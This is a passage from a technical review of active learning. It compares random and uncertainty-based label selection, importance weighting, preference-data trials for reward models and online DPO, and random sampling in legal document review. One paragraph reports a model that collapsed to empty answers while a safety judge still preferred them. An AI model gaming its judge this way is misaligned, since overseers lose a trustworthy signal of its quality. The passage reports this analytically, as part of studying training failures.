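Kazerouni and colleagues repeated the test on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, treating 0, 1 and 4 as positive and removing positives until they made up 1.5 percent of the data. The best random share was 0.2. The mix was clearly better than uncertainty sampling at around 3,000 labels, but its advantage became marginal with more labels. The researchers also varied the class balance, using Gaussian exploration, and found that the gap shrank as positives became more common and disappeared when the classes were equal in size.

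The researchers chose each reported share after seeing the results on a labeled validation set of 10,000 items. This makes the best mix look somewhat better than a share fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that a real project may not be able to search this way. When 0.5 percent of items are positive, a random validation set of 10,000 contains only about 50 positives. A team that could get those 10,000 labels would probably want to train on some of them.

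### A share that changes as labels accumulate

In the HAL experiments, one share applies from the first batch to the last. Hacohen and Weinshall, in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, argue that the best policy depends on how many labels the model already has. They analyze a simplified world in which half the data are easy and half are hard, and a separate learner handles each half. With B labels, of which a fraction q are easy items, the error in their example is

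½ · e^(−0.1qB) + ½ · e^(−0.005(1 − q)B).

The model needs 20 times as many labels on the hard half to reach the same error there. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction of easy items, q = 0.048 + 28.5/B, where B is the number of labels, as long as q is below 1. At about 63 labels, q is one half, the same as under random sampling. It is better to favor easy items below that number and hard items above it.

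Above 63 labels, the best training set can be built by combining random items with hard items. Half of the random items are easy, so if a fraction q of the best set is easy, the random items make up a fraction 2q of it.

| Total labels | Best random fraction of the training set |
|---|---|
| 63 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |

With 1,000 labels, a model trained on the best mix of hard and random items has an error of about 0.5 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for one trained only on random items. A model trained only on hard items would have an error of about 50 percent because it would never learn the easy half, so even a small share of random items makes a large difference.

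But these fractions describe the whole training set, including its random starting labels. If a team already has 152 random labels, the best way to reach 1,000 in this model is to label 848 hard items. Hacohen and Weinshall prove more generally that as batches become small relative to the labels already collected, the best batch usually comes from a single rule. Their analysis supports a random starting set more than a constant random share in every round.

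They checked the pattern by training groups of 20 image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. For small labeling budgets they used a rule that picks typical items from each cluster, and for large budgets one that picks varied items likely to change the model. They mixed each rule with random items in different proportions. The pure cluster rule was best with few labels, and the pure large-budget rule was best with many. Random items helped only during a fairly short transition between small and large budgets.

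Those results are evidence against using a fixed random share for balanced photo collections with plenty of labels. They are weaker evidence where a model may be confidently wrong, because the theory assumes that the large-budget rule samples the hard items. The theory therefore excludes any group that the model wrongly scores as easy, which is where random selection could reveal hidden errors.

Hacohen and Weinshall also built SelectAL, a procedure that uses the current labels to decide which rule to use next. *Uncertainty Herding* reports that attempts to replicate SelectAL gave inconsistent decisions and much worse performance than originally claimed. This failure is not conclusive, because there was no public code to work from and the paper was presenting a rival method. The paper also points out that SelectAL has to retrain models many times and hold back a fair number of labels for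 validation, which is hardest when labels are scarce.

Their own method changes gradually and has no switch. For a set S of labeled items, it calculates

average over the pool of U(x) · (similarity of x to the closest item in S),

where U(x) is the model's uncertainty about item x. It then adds whichever item raises this average most. If U(x) is the same everywhere, the rule simply spreads its labels to cover the pool. If each item counts as similar only to itself, the rule picks the most uncertain items.

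Two adjustments shift the method from favoring coverage to favoring uncertainty as labels accumulate. The first rescales the model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out labeled items. An early model is usually poor, so rescaling makes its uncertainty nearly the same for every item, and the method favors coverage. The second treats two items as similar only if they are no farther apart than the closest pair of labeled items. That distance shrinks as more items are labeled, which shifts the method toward uncertainty.

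The paper reports that this approach matched or beat the best existing methods in essentially all cases on five image collections, including ImageNet. The comparison with a fixed version is more relevant to the random share. When the researchers froze both adjustments, the method did worse than pure coverage with few labels and worse than uncertainty sampling with many. This is good evidence that one fixed balance doesn't suit every stage of a project.

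This doesn't mean the random share should fall to zero. Once the method has shifted to selecting by uncertainty, a group that the model gets confidently wrong has little weight in the average and may go unlabeled, just as under plain uncertainty sampling. The rescaling may not reveal the problem, because it uses held-out items from the labeled set, which may contain none of that group. The method also has no selection probabilities, so a team using it would need a separate random sample of labeled items for testing or reweighting.

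A sensible compromise is to choose most items with an adaptive rule and a small share at random. The size of the random share then depends on how many random labels are needed to find a group or measure an error rate, and that number doesn't fall just because the model has improved. None of these image experiments tested this compromise.

### Better decisions, worse ranking

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compares pure uncertainty sampling with pure random sampling but does not test a mix of the two. It is useful here because which method did better depended on the measure. The study used logistic regression on three public data sets, with 100 random splits each. Every run started with 20 correct labels, drawn to contain both classes, and added five labels at a time up to 120.

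Uncertainty sampling had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on all three data sets. Its advantage, averaged over the learning curve, was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On MAGIC, where the task is to separate gamma rays from background events in a set of 19,020 telescope records, the results after 120 labels were mixed.

| Measure on MAGIC | Uncertainty minus random, in percentage points |
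|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +1.1 |
| Average precision | −2.2 |
| Gamma rays found, with 1% of background events accepted | −3.2 |
| Gamma rays found, with 5% of background events accepted | −8.3 |
| Gamma rays found, with 10% of background events accepted | −9.2 |

Balanced accuracy uses one cutoff, the point at which the model switches from one class to the other. Average precision depends on how well the model ranks all the items, and the last three rows depend on much stricter cutoffs. Uncertainty sampling selects items near the cutoff that balanced accuracy uses. A plausible explanation is that it improved the model there and worsened the ranking elsewhere, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

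The strict cutoffs matter more for this telescope, because mistaking background for a gamma ray is a worse error than missing one. A team that looked only at balanced accuracy would have chosen the wrong policy. Random labels might protect the ranking, since they cover the whole range of scores, but the study had no mixed arm and so can't show how many would be enough. In the uncertainty arm, the 20 starting labels were not chosen for uncertainty. They made up a sixth of the final total and didn't prevent the loss.

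The study also compared flipping labels completely at random with flipping them more often for items that were difficult for a separate model. On breast cancer data, noise concentrated on difficult items reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random noise did, for most noise rates up to 20 percent. The other two data sets showed no such pattern. Even at an average noise rate of 30 percent, uncertainty sampling still had a higher average balanced accuracy over the learning curve on every data set.

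Uy extended the breast cancer test, with clean labels, to 400 labels. The advantage of uncertainty sampling peaked at 2.5 points after 35 labels and fell to 0.3 by 400. By then nearly 90 percent of the pool of about 455 items had been labeled under each policy, so the results could hardly differ. The early peak is more interesting, because with deep networks uncertainty sampling often does worst when labels are few. A simple model with a reasonable starting set can give useful uncertainty estimates after only 20 labels.

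### Why weights fade in neural networks

The mixes above added random items to the training set, but neither the HAL algorithm nor the alternating rule gives those items extra weight. Importance-weighting theory suggests that weights should help, because they restore the population's proportions. But Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights on a neural network can largely disappear during training.

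In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and recorded how often the networks answered "dog". Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the answers. As training continued and the networks fitted their training images, networks with very different class weights came to give similar answers.

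The reason is easiest to see for a network flexible enough to adjust its score for each training item separately. Let s be the score for the correct label. With the logarithmic loss and a weight of w, gradient descent raises s at the rate

w / (1 + e^s),

so after a long training time t, s is close to ln(w · t). The weight adds ln(w) to the score, and that amount stays the same while the score itself keeps growing.

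In the running example, the coin-flip mix gives an item at the floor 21 times the weight of one with five times the average uncertainty, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(21), or about 3. When the lightly weighted item scores 7, the heavily weighted one scores about 10. Later, the scores might be 14 and 17. The model is then almost certain about both, and the relative difference keeps shrinking.

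In a real network, items share parameters, so the weights can still affect which solution training finds. But for a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss approaches the same boundary for any set of positive weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalization, both common techniques, restored some of the weights' effect in deep networks, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. If the L2 penalty prevents the scores from growing indefinitely, the model has to trade some accuracy on one item for accuracy on another, and the weights influence that choice.

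Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced part of the problem to the logarithmic loss, which falls exponentially as the score grows. They proposed losses that fall more slowly, as a power of the score, and showed that weights can then keep their influence even when the model fits all its training data. In the simple case above, a loss of 1/s makes the score grow in proportion to the cube root of w · t. A weight ratio of 21 then keeps one score about 2.8 times as large as the other, however long training lasts. A different loss can therefore prevent the fading, but a team that trains with the logarithmic loss can't assume its weights will have their intended effect.

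### When removing the bias doesn't help

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, asked whether correcting the bias improves actively trained models at all. They derived weights for items drawn one at a time from a finite pool without replacement. If the pool has N items, the final number of labels is M, and the item chosen at step m had probability q_m of being chosen at that step, its weight is

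1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1).

Under uniform sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also 1 if the team labels the whole pool, because there is no selection to correct for. As with the earlier weights, the correction is unbiased only if every remaining item has a nonzero chance of being selected at each step.

Removing the bias improved the fitted model in linear regression, but it made little difference or made performance worse in Bayesian neural networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The paper attributes the neural network result to a second bias that works in the opposite direction. A network that has fitted its training items has a lower loss on them than on new items, while active selection raises the training loss by filling the training set with difficult items.

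Overfitting lowers the training loss and selecting difficult items raises it, so the two biases partly cancel, and correcting only one can make the total bias worse. Suppose a network's true average loss is 0.5. Overfitting might reduce the loss on random training items to 0.2, whereas the loss on a training set full of difficult items might be 0.35. Weights that correct for the selection would lower the estimate to about 0.2, farther from the true value.

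This argument is incomplete. Training depends on which model has the lowest loss, so an estimate that is too low by the same amount for every model would still select the right one. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation with a kind of network that averages its predictions over different depths and overfits relatively little. If the second bias were the full explanation, the correction should have helped these networks, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that variance is also part of the explanation, because weights reduce bias but make the fitted model depend more heavily on a few labels.

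Both mechanisms matter most when labels are scarce, which is when people use active learning. A network trained on 1,000 labels is likely to overfit, and a few large weights can strongly affect it early in training. With many more labels the variance falls, but if the network still fits every item, the weights may have little effect, for the reason Byrd and Lipton found.

### The random items or their weights

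For flexible networks, most of the protection seems to come from the random items themselves rather than from their importance weights. Weights can't reveal an error in a group that has no labels, and once the group has ten labeled items, a large network can usually fit them whether their weight is 1 or 5. Whether the network then corrects its errors on the rest of the group depends on how well it generalizes from those ten. The HAL results are consistent with this, because the mix improved a neural network trained without importance weights.

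For simple models, the weights can be essential. Without them, the threshold learner in the four-group example kept its error because it couldn't fit all its labels. The linear regression results of Farquhar and colleagues also suggest this. Strong regularization or a short training run can put a neural network in a similar position by preventing it from fitting all its training items.

No experiment described here varied the random share and the weights together. Such a test would train the same network on the same mixed labels with and without weights, at several random shares and training lengths. Until then, a team training a large network has more reason to buy additional random labels than to put large weights on the few it has. It should still record the selection probabilities, because they take almost no space to store and the weights remain valid for measuring error on labels that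 the network hasn't trained on.

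## Experiments on preference data

Trials on preference data give conflicting results on whether uncertainty-based selection beats random selection. The trials described here compare only the two extremes, r = 0 and r = 1, so they give only indirect evidence about adding a random share. If uncertainty-based selection wins by a wide margin, each randomly selected label gives up a meaningful training benefit, but if the two methods tie, a team can have a random test set with almost no loss to training.

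If the random labels do no harm, a mix needs at most about 1/(1 − r) times as many labels as the active rule alone, because it still uses (1 − r)B labels on that rule. At r = 0.2 that is 1.25 times. The earlier factor of 1/r, which is 5 here, limits how far a weighted mix can fall behind passive learning. A small random share therefore requires few extra labels when the active rule works, but it gives only weak protection when the rule fails.

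### Disagreement and information gain

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) chose the queries on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and compared this with random queries. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles of language reward models.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran the comparison with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. They used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and a robotic hand that twirls a pen. A simulated judge compared two short stretches of behavior and picked the one with the higher true reward, but erred on roughly 5 to 15 percent of labels. Each reward model was a small neural network that started with 8 labels and got 60 more from a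 pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik repeated every run with 12 random seeds.

Their main selection rule is information gain. The learner draws several plausible reward models, all consistent with the labels so far, and scores each pair by

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions).

Suppose every plausible model gives a pair a probability of 0.5. Both terms are then 1 bit and the gain is zero, because the models all make the same prediction. If half the models give 0.05 and the other half 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is about 0.71 bits, because either label would be strong evidence against half of the models. The uncertainty score u(x) is 1 in both cases. Preference data can contain many true ties, so a rule that scores both cases the same may waste many labels on them.

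The table gives the difference between active and random queries in the area under the learning curve. The curve plots the log-likelihood of held-out choices (the negative of the log loss), so higher is better.

| How the method represents uncertainty | Active minus random | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
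| Sampling the last layer's parameters | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter in a subspace (the paper's method) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout at prediction time | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained a lot from active queries, but the paper's own method gained only about 0.01. When both used active queries, the paper's method beat the ensemble by 0.05, so with random queries it would still beat the active ensemble by about 0.04. In this experiment, changing how the reward model learned helped more than changing which pairs the judge saw.

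The selection rule also mattered. When the researchers replaced information gain with ensemble-style disagreement or with the entropy of the average prediction, active queries no longer helped either of the two best methods. The entropy rule ranks pairs in the same order as u(x), so it directly tests plain uncertainty sampling, which did no better than random selection.

These results come from experiments with only 60 labels and simulated judges. A random share of 0.2 would be 12 of those labels, and 12 random items have only a 46 percent chance of including any from a group that makes up 5 percent of the pool. In a side test with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods predicted the choices well, which the paper attributes to annotators having different preferences. Policies trained on reward models from the different active methods performed about equally well, so a better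 fit to the judge's choices didn't produce better behavior.

### Human labels and a linear reward model

The best evidence for active selection on human preferences comes from Zhao and Jun. Their greedy rule combines two things that other methods use separately. For each pair, it calculates a confidence interval for the gap between the two scores, and picks the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated gap|.

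A positive value means that the interval includes zero, so the learner can't yet tell which answer people prefer. Three pairs show how the rule differs from the alternatives:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, the nearest to a tie. A rule that uses only the width of the interval picks C, although its sign is already clear. The greedy rule picks B, where the model favors one side based on little evidence. This rule therefore does some of the exploring that a random share is meant to do, as long as the intervals accurately reflect the model's uncertainty.

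Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, a public collection of human choices between two answers. They turned each answer into numbers with a frozen language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a linear layer on top. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and the results average 50 runs with different splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five alternatives, including random and uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but nearly caught up later. A rule from classical experimental design did well early but then improved more slowly.

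The researchers also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule beat every alternative at all three label budgets, though some confidence intervals for its lead included zero. The paper reports each lead as a percentage of the alternative's own gain over picking an answer at random, so a large percentage can mean a small difference in quality.

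A random share matters more in the synthetic test. The pool held 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty were easy, with large gaps that pointed in many directions, and 40 were hard, with small gaps along one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, so it learned little about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled the sign of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. With a random share of r = 0.2, about 2,400 of those labels would have gone to easy pairs, or 40 per pair.

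However, the criterion counts a pair as settled only when the estimated gap exceeds the estimated uncertainty, and a model can predict a choice correctly without meeting it. So the test shows that uncertainty sampling can leave a model with poor evidence for many of its predictions, but not that those predictions were wrong.

A second example from the paper gives an idea of how many extra labels a random share needs when the active rule is good. Each of d pairs has its own parameter. All but one have a gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a clear pair needs one label and the close one needs 1/ε². Spreading labels almost evenly takes d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule takes d + 1/ε². With 15 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 labels against 115. A mix with r = 0.2 would need at most about 144, because four-fifths of its labels still follow the greedy rule.

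### Random pairs in online training

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came to the opposite conclusion about active selection, but they were training something different. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself on preference pairs. For two answers a and b, DPO compares the current model's probabilities π with those of a frozen starting copy π₀:

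h = β · [ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) ],

where β is a constant. It then treats h as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the online version, the model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them.

The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest |h|. The second step is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. *CoAct* has a baseline with the same first step, but it then picks near-ties. Both papers cite the same 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues.

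This choice limits what we can learn from the trial. In DPO, a label changes the model in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. On a tie that factor is 0.5. On a pair with a gap of 3, it is about 0.05 if the label agrees with the model and 0.95 if it disagrees. Picking pairs with large gaps therefore helps only if the model is often wrong about them. At the first step the rule can't rank pairs, because the model is identical to its frozen copy and every h is zero.

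The trial covered four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set. All labels came from AI judges. These were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa, which the researchers treated as weak; Skywork, which they treated as strong; and Beaver, which is specialized in safety. The training settings imply about 10,000 labeled pairs per run, with four updates for each pair. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

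The reported results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each with three runs per method. This table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate, and the number that lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average.

| Task | Combinations | Random had higher win rate | Active had higher win rate | Large accuracy loss, random | Large accuracy loss, active |
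|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but some of the clearest favor random selection. With GPT-5 as the judge on UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7 percent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0 percent after active selection, no better than the starting model. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85.1 percent with random pairs and 66.4 percent with actively selected pairs.

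The researchers suggest that selection adds little because a model's own fresh answers already form a rich pool and a well-trained model needs only small adjustments. The large-gap rule could also explain the result. Because the researchers tested only one active method, the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. They don't claim that the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

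Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds rather than 9 for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model. If each cycle adds 64 pairs, the extra time is less than 3 seconds per label. That is a long delay when another model does the judging, but trivial when a person has to read two long answers. Such a large ratio is not typical of active selection. In the control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's method took 12.1 minutes with active queries and 9.9 with random ones.

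### When random selection was less stable

Active selection was sometimes safer than random selection in this trial. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random pairs and +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it changed by −12.35 ± 14.08 with random pairs and −0.39 ± 0.84 with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, even if it doesn't save labels.

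With three runs, an average of −9.55 and a spread of 15.90 fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed, rather than a steady loss. The other large losses in the table also fit a single run collapsing. If this is right, about 6 of 81 random runs and 3 of 81 active runs collapsed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Active selection also didn't always prevent collapse. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.11 points with random pairs and changed by −9.42 ± 18.90 with active ones. All the evidence that active selection protects a model comes from harmlessness, where three of 36 runs collapsed with random pairs and none of 36 did with active ones. This justifies a closer look at safety training, but it is too little evidence to establish a rule.

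The judge may have contributed more to the collapses than the selection method did. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. From step 500 on, the model's answers were empty, but its win rate with the judge was above 70 percent. An empty answer can't be harmful, which may be why a safety judge preferred it. Random selection doesn't correct systematic labeling mistakes, so having the same judge label randomly chosen items wouldn't have helped.

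In this case, a random share may not work as insurance. If active selection prevented collapses by filtering out certain pairs, the random part of a mix would let some of those pairs back in. It is unknown whether a few would be enough to cause a collapse. A team that trains a model directly on preferences can at least watch for collapse by tracking answer length and running benchmarks that don't depend on the judge.

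It is also unclear how much of this applies to reward models. A collapse in online DPO reinforces itself because the model trains on answers it generates. A reward model trained on a fixed pool of pairs has no such feedback loop, although one can appear later when another model trains against its scores.

### Confident mistakes in reasoning tasks

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a model's confidence harms its training. The labels are correct answers to math and logic problems, not preferences. The model answers each problem eight times and earns a reward for each correct answer. If a problem has no known answer, the most common of the eight answers is treated as correct. Training only on these majority votes improves the model for a while, but then the model learns to repeat wrong majority answers and its performance collapses.

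The researchers bought correct answers for 20 percent of the problems and used majority votes for the rest. They compared random selection with an entropy rule, which picks the problems on which the eight answers vary most. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks. CARE is the paper's own method.

| Model | No labels | 20% random | 20% by entropy | 20% by CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
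| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The entropy rule beat random selection on only one of the four models, and neither was reliably better than buying no labels. The majority votes that remained on the unlabeled problems seem to have done so much damage that it hardly mattered which labels were bought. Results improved for all of these selection rules when the researchers trained on the purchased labels alone.

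Entropy is a poor guide here because it can be low even when the majority vote is wrong. Suppose seven of the eight answers agree on a wrong number and the eighth is right. The majority vote rewards the seven wrong answers and penalizes the correct one. But because the entropy is low, the rule selects a problem with eight different answers instead. The paper measures the harm as the distance between the normalized rewards from the vote and those from the true answer. That distance is 5.7 for the first problem, the largest possible with eight answers. For the second, it is 4.3 if one of the answers is right and the vote settles on another.

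CARE tries to predict this harm before buying a label. One small classifier estimates whether the majority vote is correct, and the learner keeps the votes that look most reliable. A second classifier ranks the remaining problems by expected harm, and the learner buys labels for those at the top and discards the rest. Part of the gain therefore comes from discarding bad votes, not from choosing better labels. In an ablation on the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the second classifier with a random choice among the remaining problems reduced performance, so the ranking also helped.

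Wang and colleagues didn't test a random share, but their design has an obvious place for one. In the paper's selection step, the problems that look most reliable never get a true label, and the classifiers learn from the labels the learner requests. If the first classifier is confidently wrong about some type of problem, little in the loop would correct it. Labeling a random few of the supposedly reliable problems would measure how often that happens. The same applies to any preference data in which a model labels the easy pairs and people label the hard ones.

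### The missing experiment

Some recent methods for preference data use randomness, though not as a fixed share of the labels. One of the rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws a random score for each answer between its lower and upper bound and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws until a different answer scores highest, and after too many failed attempts, it picks the second answer uniformly at random. The rule always uses this fallback when one answer's lower bound is above every other answer's upper bound, so the fallback adds randomness where the model is most confident about the best answer. But it only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so it can't find a type of prompt that the selection rule neglects.

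A trial that varies the random share r while holding everything else constant is missing. It could start with a pool of pairs that people have already labeled, hide the labels, and reveal 1,000 of them in separate runs with r set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Each run should use the same reward model, starting labels and active rule. It would be worth testing both plain uncertainty sampling and information gain, because a random share may add less to a rule that already explores.

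The pool should contain a group that the starting model gets confidently wrong, such as a topic that makes up 5 percent of the pairs and is absent from the starting labels. At r = 0.05, the 50 random labels would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one pair from that group, but would include only two or three on average, compared with ten at r = 0.2. The trial could then show how many of these pairs are needed to correct the model.

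The group would also need its own test set, with about 290 pairs for a margin of error of 5 points around an accuracy of 75 percent. A uniformly random test set would need nearly 6,000 pairs to include that many from the group.

Zhao and Jun's setup would make a good first version, since retraining a linear layer takes little enough compute to allow many runs. If accuracy varies by 2 points from run to run, detecting a 1-point difference between two shares takes just over 60 runs of each, or fewer if every share uses the same splits of the data. A second version should train the whole network, because a linear layer may be unable to fix one topic without losing accuracy on another, as in the four-group example.

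Rare collapses would be much harder to study. If the true collapse rates are 6 in 81 runs for random selection and 3 in 81 for active selection, a trial would need about 600 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three runs per setting, the online DPO results can show that collapses happen under both methods, but not how their frequency depends on the random share.

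## How practitioners set the share for reward-model data

No trial has compared several random shares on preference data, so a team has to choose r by copying other projects or by working out what it needs the random labels for. Other projects offer little guidance, because only one of those described here gives a figure for uniform random sampling, 10 percent, and it used the labels to correct measurements, not to train a reward model. It is better for a team to work out how many random labels it needs and divide that by the total number of labels in its budget to get r.

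### What data collectors report

In 2023, OpenAI researchers testing active learning for math reward models split their labeling 80/20 between two groups of solutions, both chosen by score rather than at random. The test accompanied PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgments on single steps of math solutions. The researchers trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they picked for labeling, 80 percent were the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. The other 20 percent were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong, which kept the data from consisting almost entirely of wrong solutions.

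They estimated that this rule was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform selection. A larger reward model supplied the labels in the test, so the figure doesn't reflect human labeling errors. They also tried retraining the selector repeatedly as labels came in. The process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better.

The rule could work without random labels partly because software can check the final answer to a math problem. This lets the team find confident mistakes, which are high-scoring solutions with wrong answers, before paying for labels. Preference data rarely have such a check, so the same split would give much less protection.

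Markov and colleagues included a random stream but didn't publish its size. They changed the mix over time as traffic shifted and as different categories needed work. Their results imply an upper limit on the random share in their experiment. About 60 percent of the items the mix selected were safe, compared with 97 percent of purely random items. Even if the other two streams had selected no safe items, the random stream could have supplied at most 62 percent of the labels, assuming the later re-weighting didn't change the proportions.

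That experiment compared the mix with purely random selection at equal label counts, and the mix improved the model more in every category. For hateful content that threatens violence, the mix did better because it contained more examples. Such content made up 0.03 percent of random items and 0.67 percent of the mix, so three rounds of 2,000 labels would yield about two examples at random and about 40 with the mix. The experiment didn't test selection without random items, so it can't show whether including them helped.

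The 10 percent figure comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the false conclusions researchers can reach when language models label their data. In one of its procedures, people label texts chosen because the model is likely to be wrong on them, with 10 percent uniform sampling mixed in. The stated reason is stability, which explains why the share is above zero but not why it is 10 percent. In the earlier two-group example with the overconfident model, a share of 0.1 would leave the variance more than twice as high as under uniform sampling.

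Other projects rely on diversity rules or quotas. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of Arabic, French and Swahili texts about online gender-based violence, has roughly 1,000 labels per language. Its annotators first labeled a batch chosen for variety by clustering, then batches chosen for both uncertainty and diversity. None of the listed batches was drawn uniformly at random, though the clustered batch may still have reached some neglected topics.

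*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta collected preference data for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team removed near-duplicate prompts, then adjusted the sample to match either real traffic or chosen targets. At least 10 percent of the sample had to be first turns of conversations, and no character could supply more than 3 percent. The paper reports these quotas but not a uniform random share. Quotas work well for covering groups that a team already knows about, but a random draw can also reach groups that nobody has listed.

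### Sampling what the software excluded

Legal document review has a more developed practice, because a party to a lawsuit may have to show that its search didn't miss too much. In technology-assisted review, a classifier decides which documents lawyers read. The documents that a search leaves out are called the null set. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain documents were missing. That offer has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling, because a party that has never seen the missing documents may have no reason to suspect that they exist.

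Special Master Maura Grossman, whose role included resolving disputes over the document search, set out a full procedure in an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018). After a review with a classifier, the party draws 500 random documents from those it found responsive (covered by the other side's requests), 500 from those a person marked as not responsive, and 2,000 from those the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all 3,000. The party scales each result up to the size of its group and estimates recall as

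found / (found + wrongly rejected + never reviewed),

counting only responsive documents.

Suppose the three groups hold 100,000, 100,000 and 800,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 25 and 50 responsive documents in the respective samples. The estimated totals are 90,000 responsive documents found, 5,000 wrongly rejected and 20,000 never reviewed, so recall is about 78 percent. Each of the 50 hits among the excluded documents represents about 400 responsive documents, and chance variation in that count alone could put recall between about 74 and 82 percent.

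Under the order, 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review, but it also matters whether the missed documents are new and important. A team training a reward model could likewise use its random labels to check how serious the model's errors are as well as how many there are, since ten errors on trivial differences in wording may matter less than one on a dangerous request.

Markov and colleagues audited their labelers without a random sample of all items. For each category, auditors checked ten items labeled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50 percent. This is efficient when undesired content is rare, but the auditors never see undesired items that both the model and the labelers missed.

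Courts have also approved random draws for training. In *Pretrial Order No. 44* (United States District Court, N.D. Florida), the supplemental training sets include 900 documents drawn at random from the 250,000 that scored highest below the classifier's cutoff. They also include smaller random samples from documents with a score of 50 and from five groups defined by search terms. Sampling at random within a band of scores focuses on documents near the cutoff and keeps the selection probability known (about 0.0036 for the main sample).

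The Illinois order sets the sample at 3,000 documents regardless of the size of the collection, although a party can object if that is too burdensome. The sample would be 3 percent of a collection of 100,000 documents and 0.03 percent of a collection of ten million. A team collecting preference pairs can also start with a number of randomly chosen pairs instead of a percentage.

### From requirements to a share

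The calculation has four steps:

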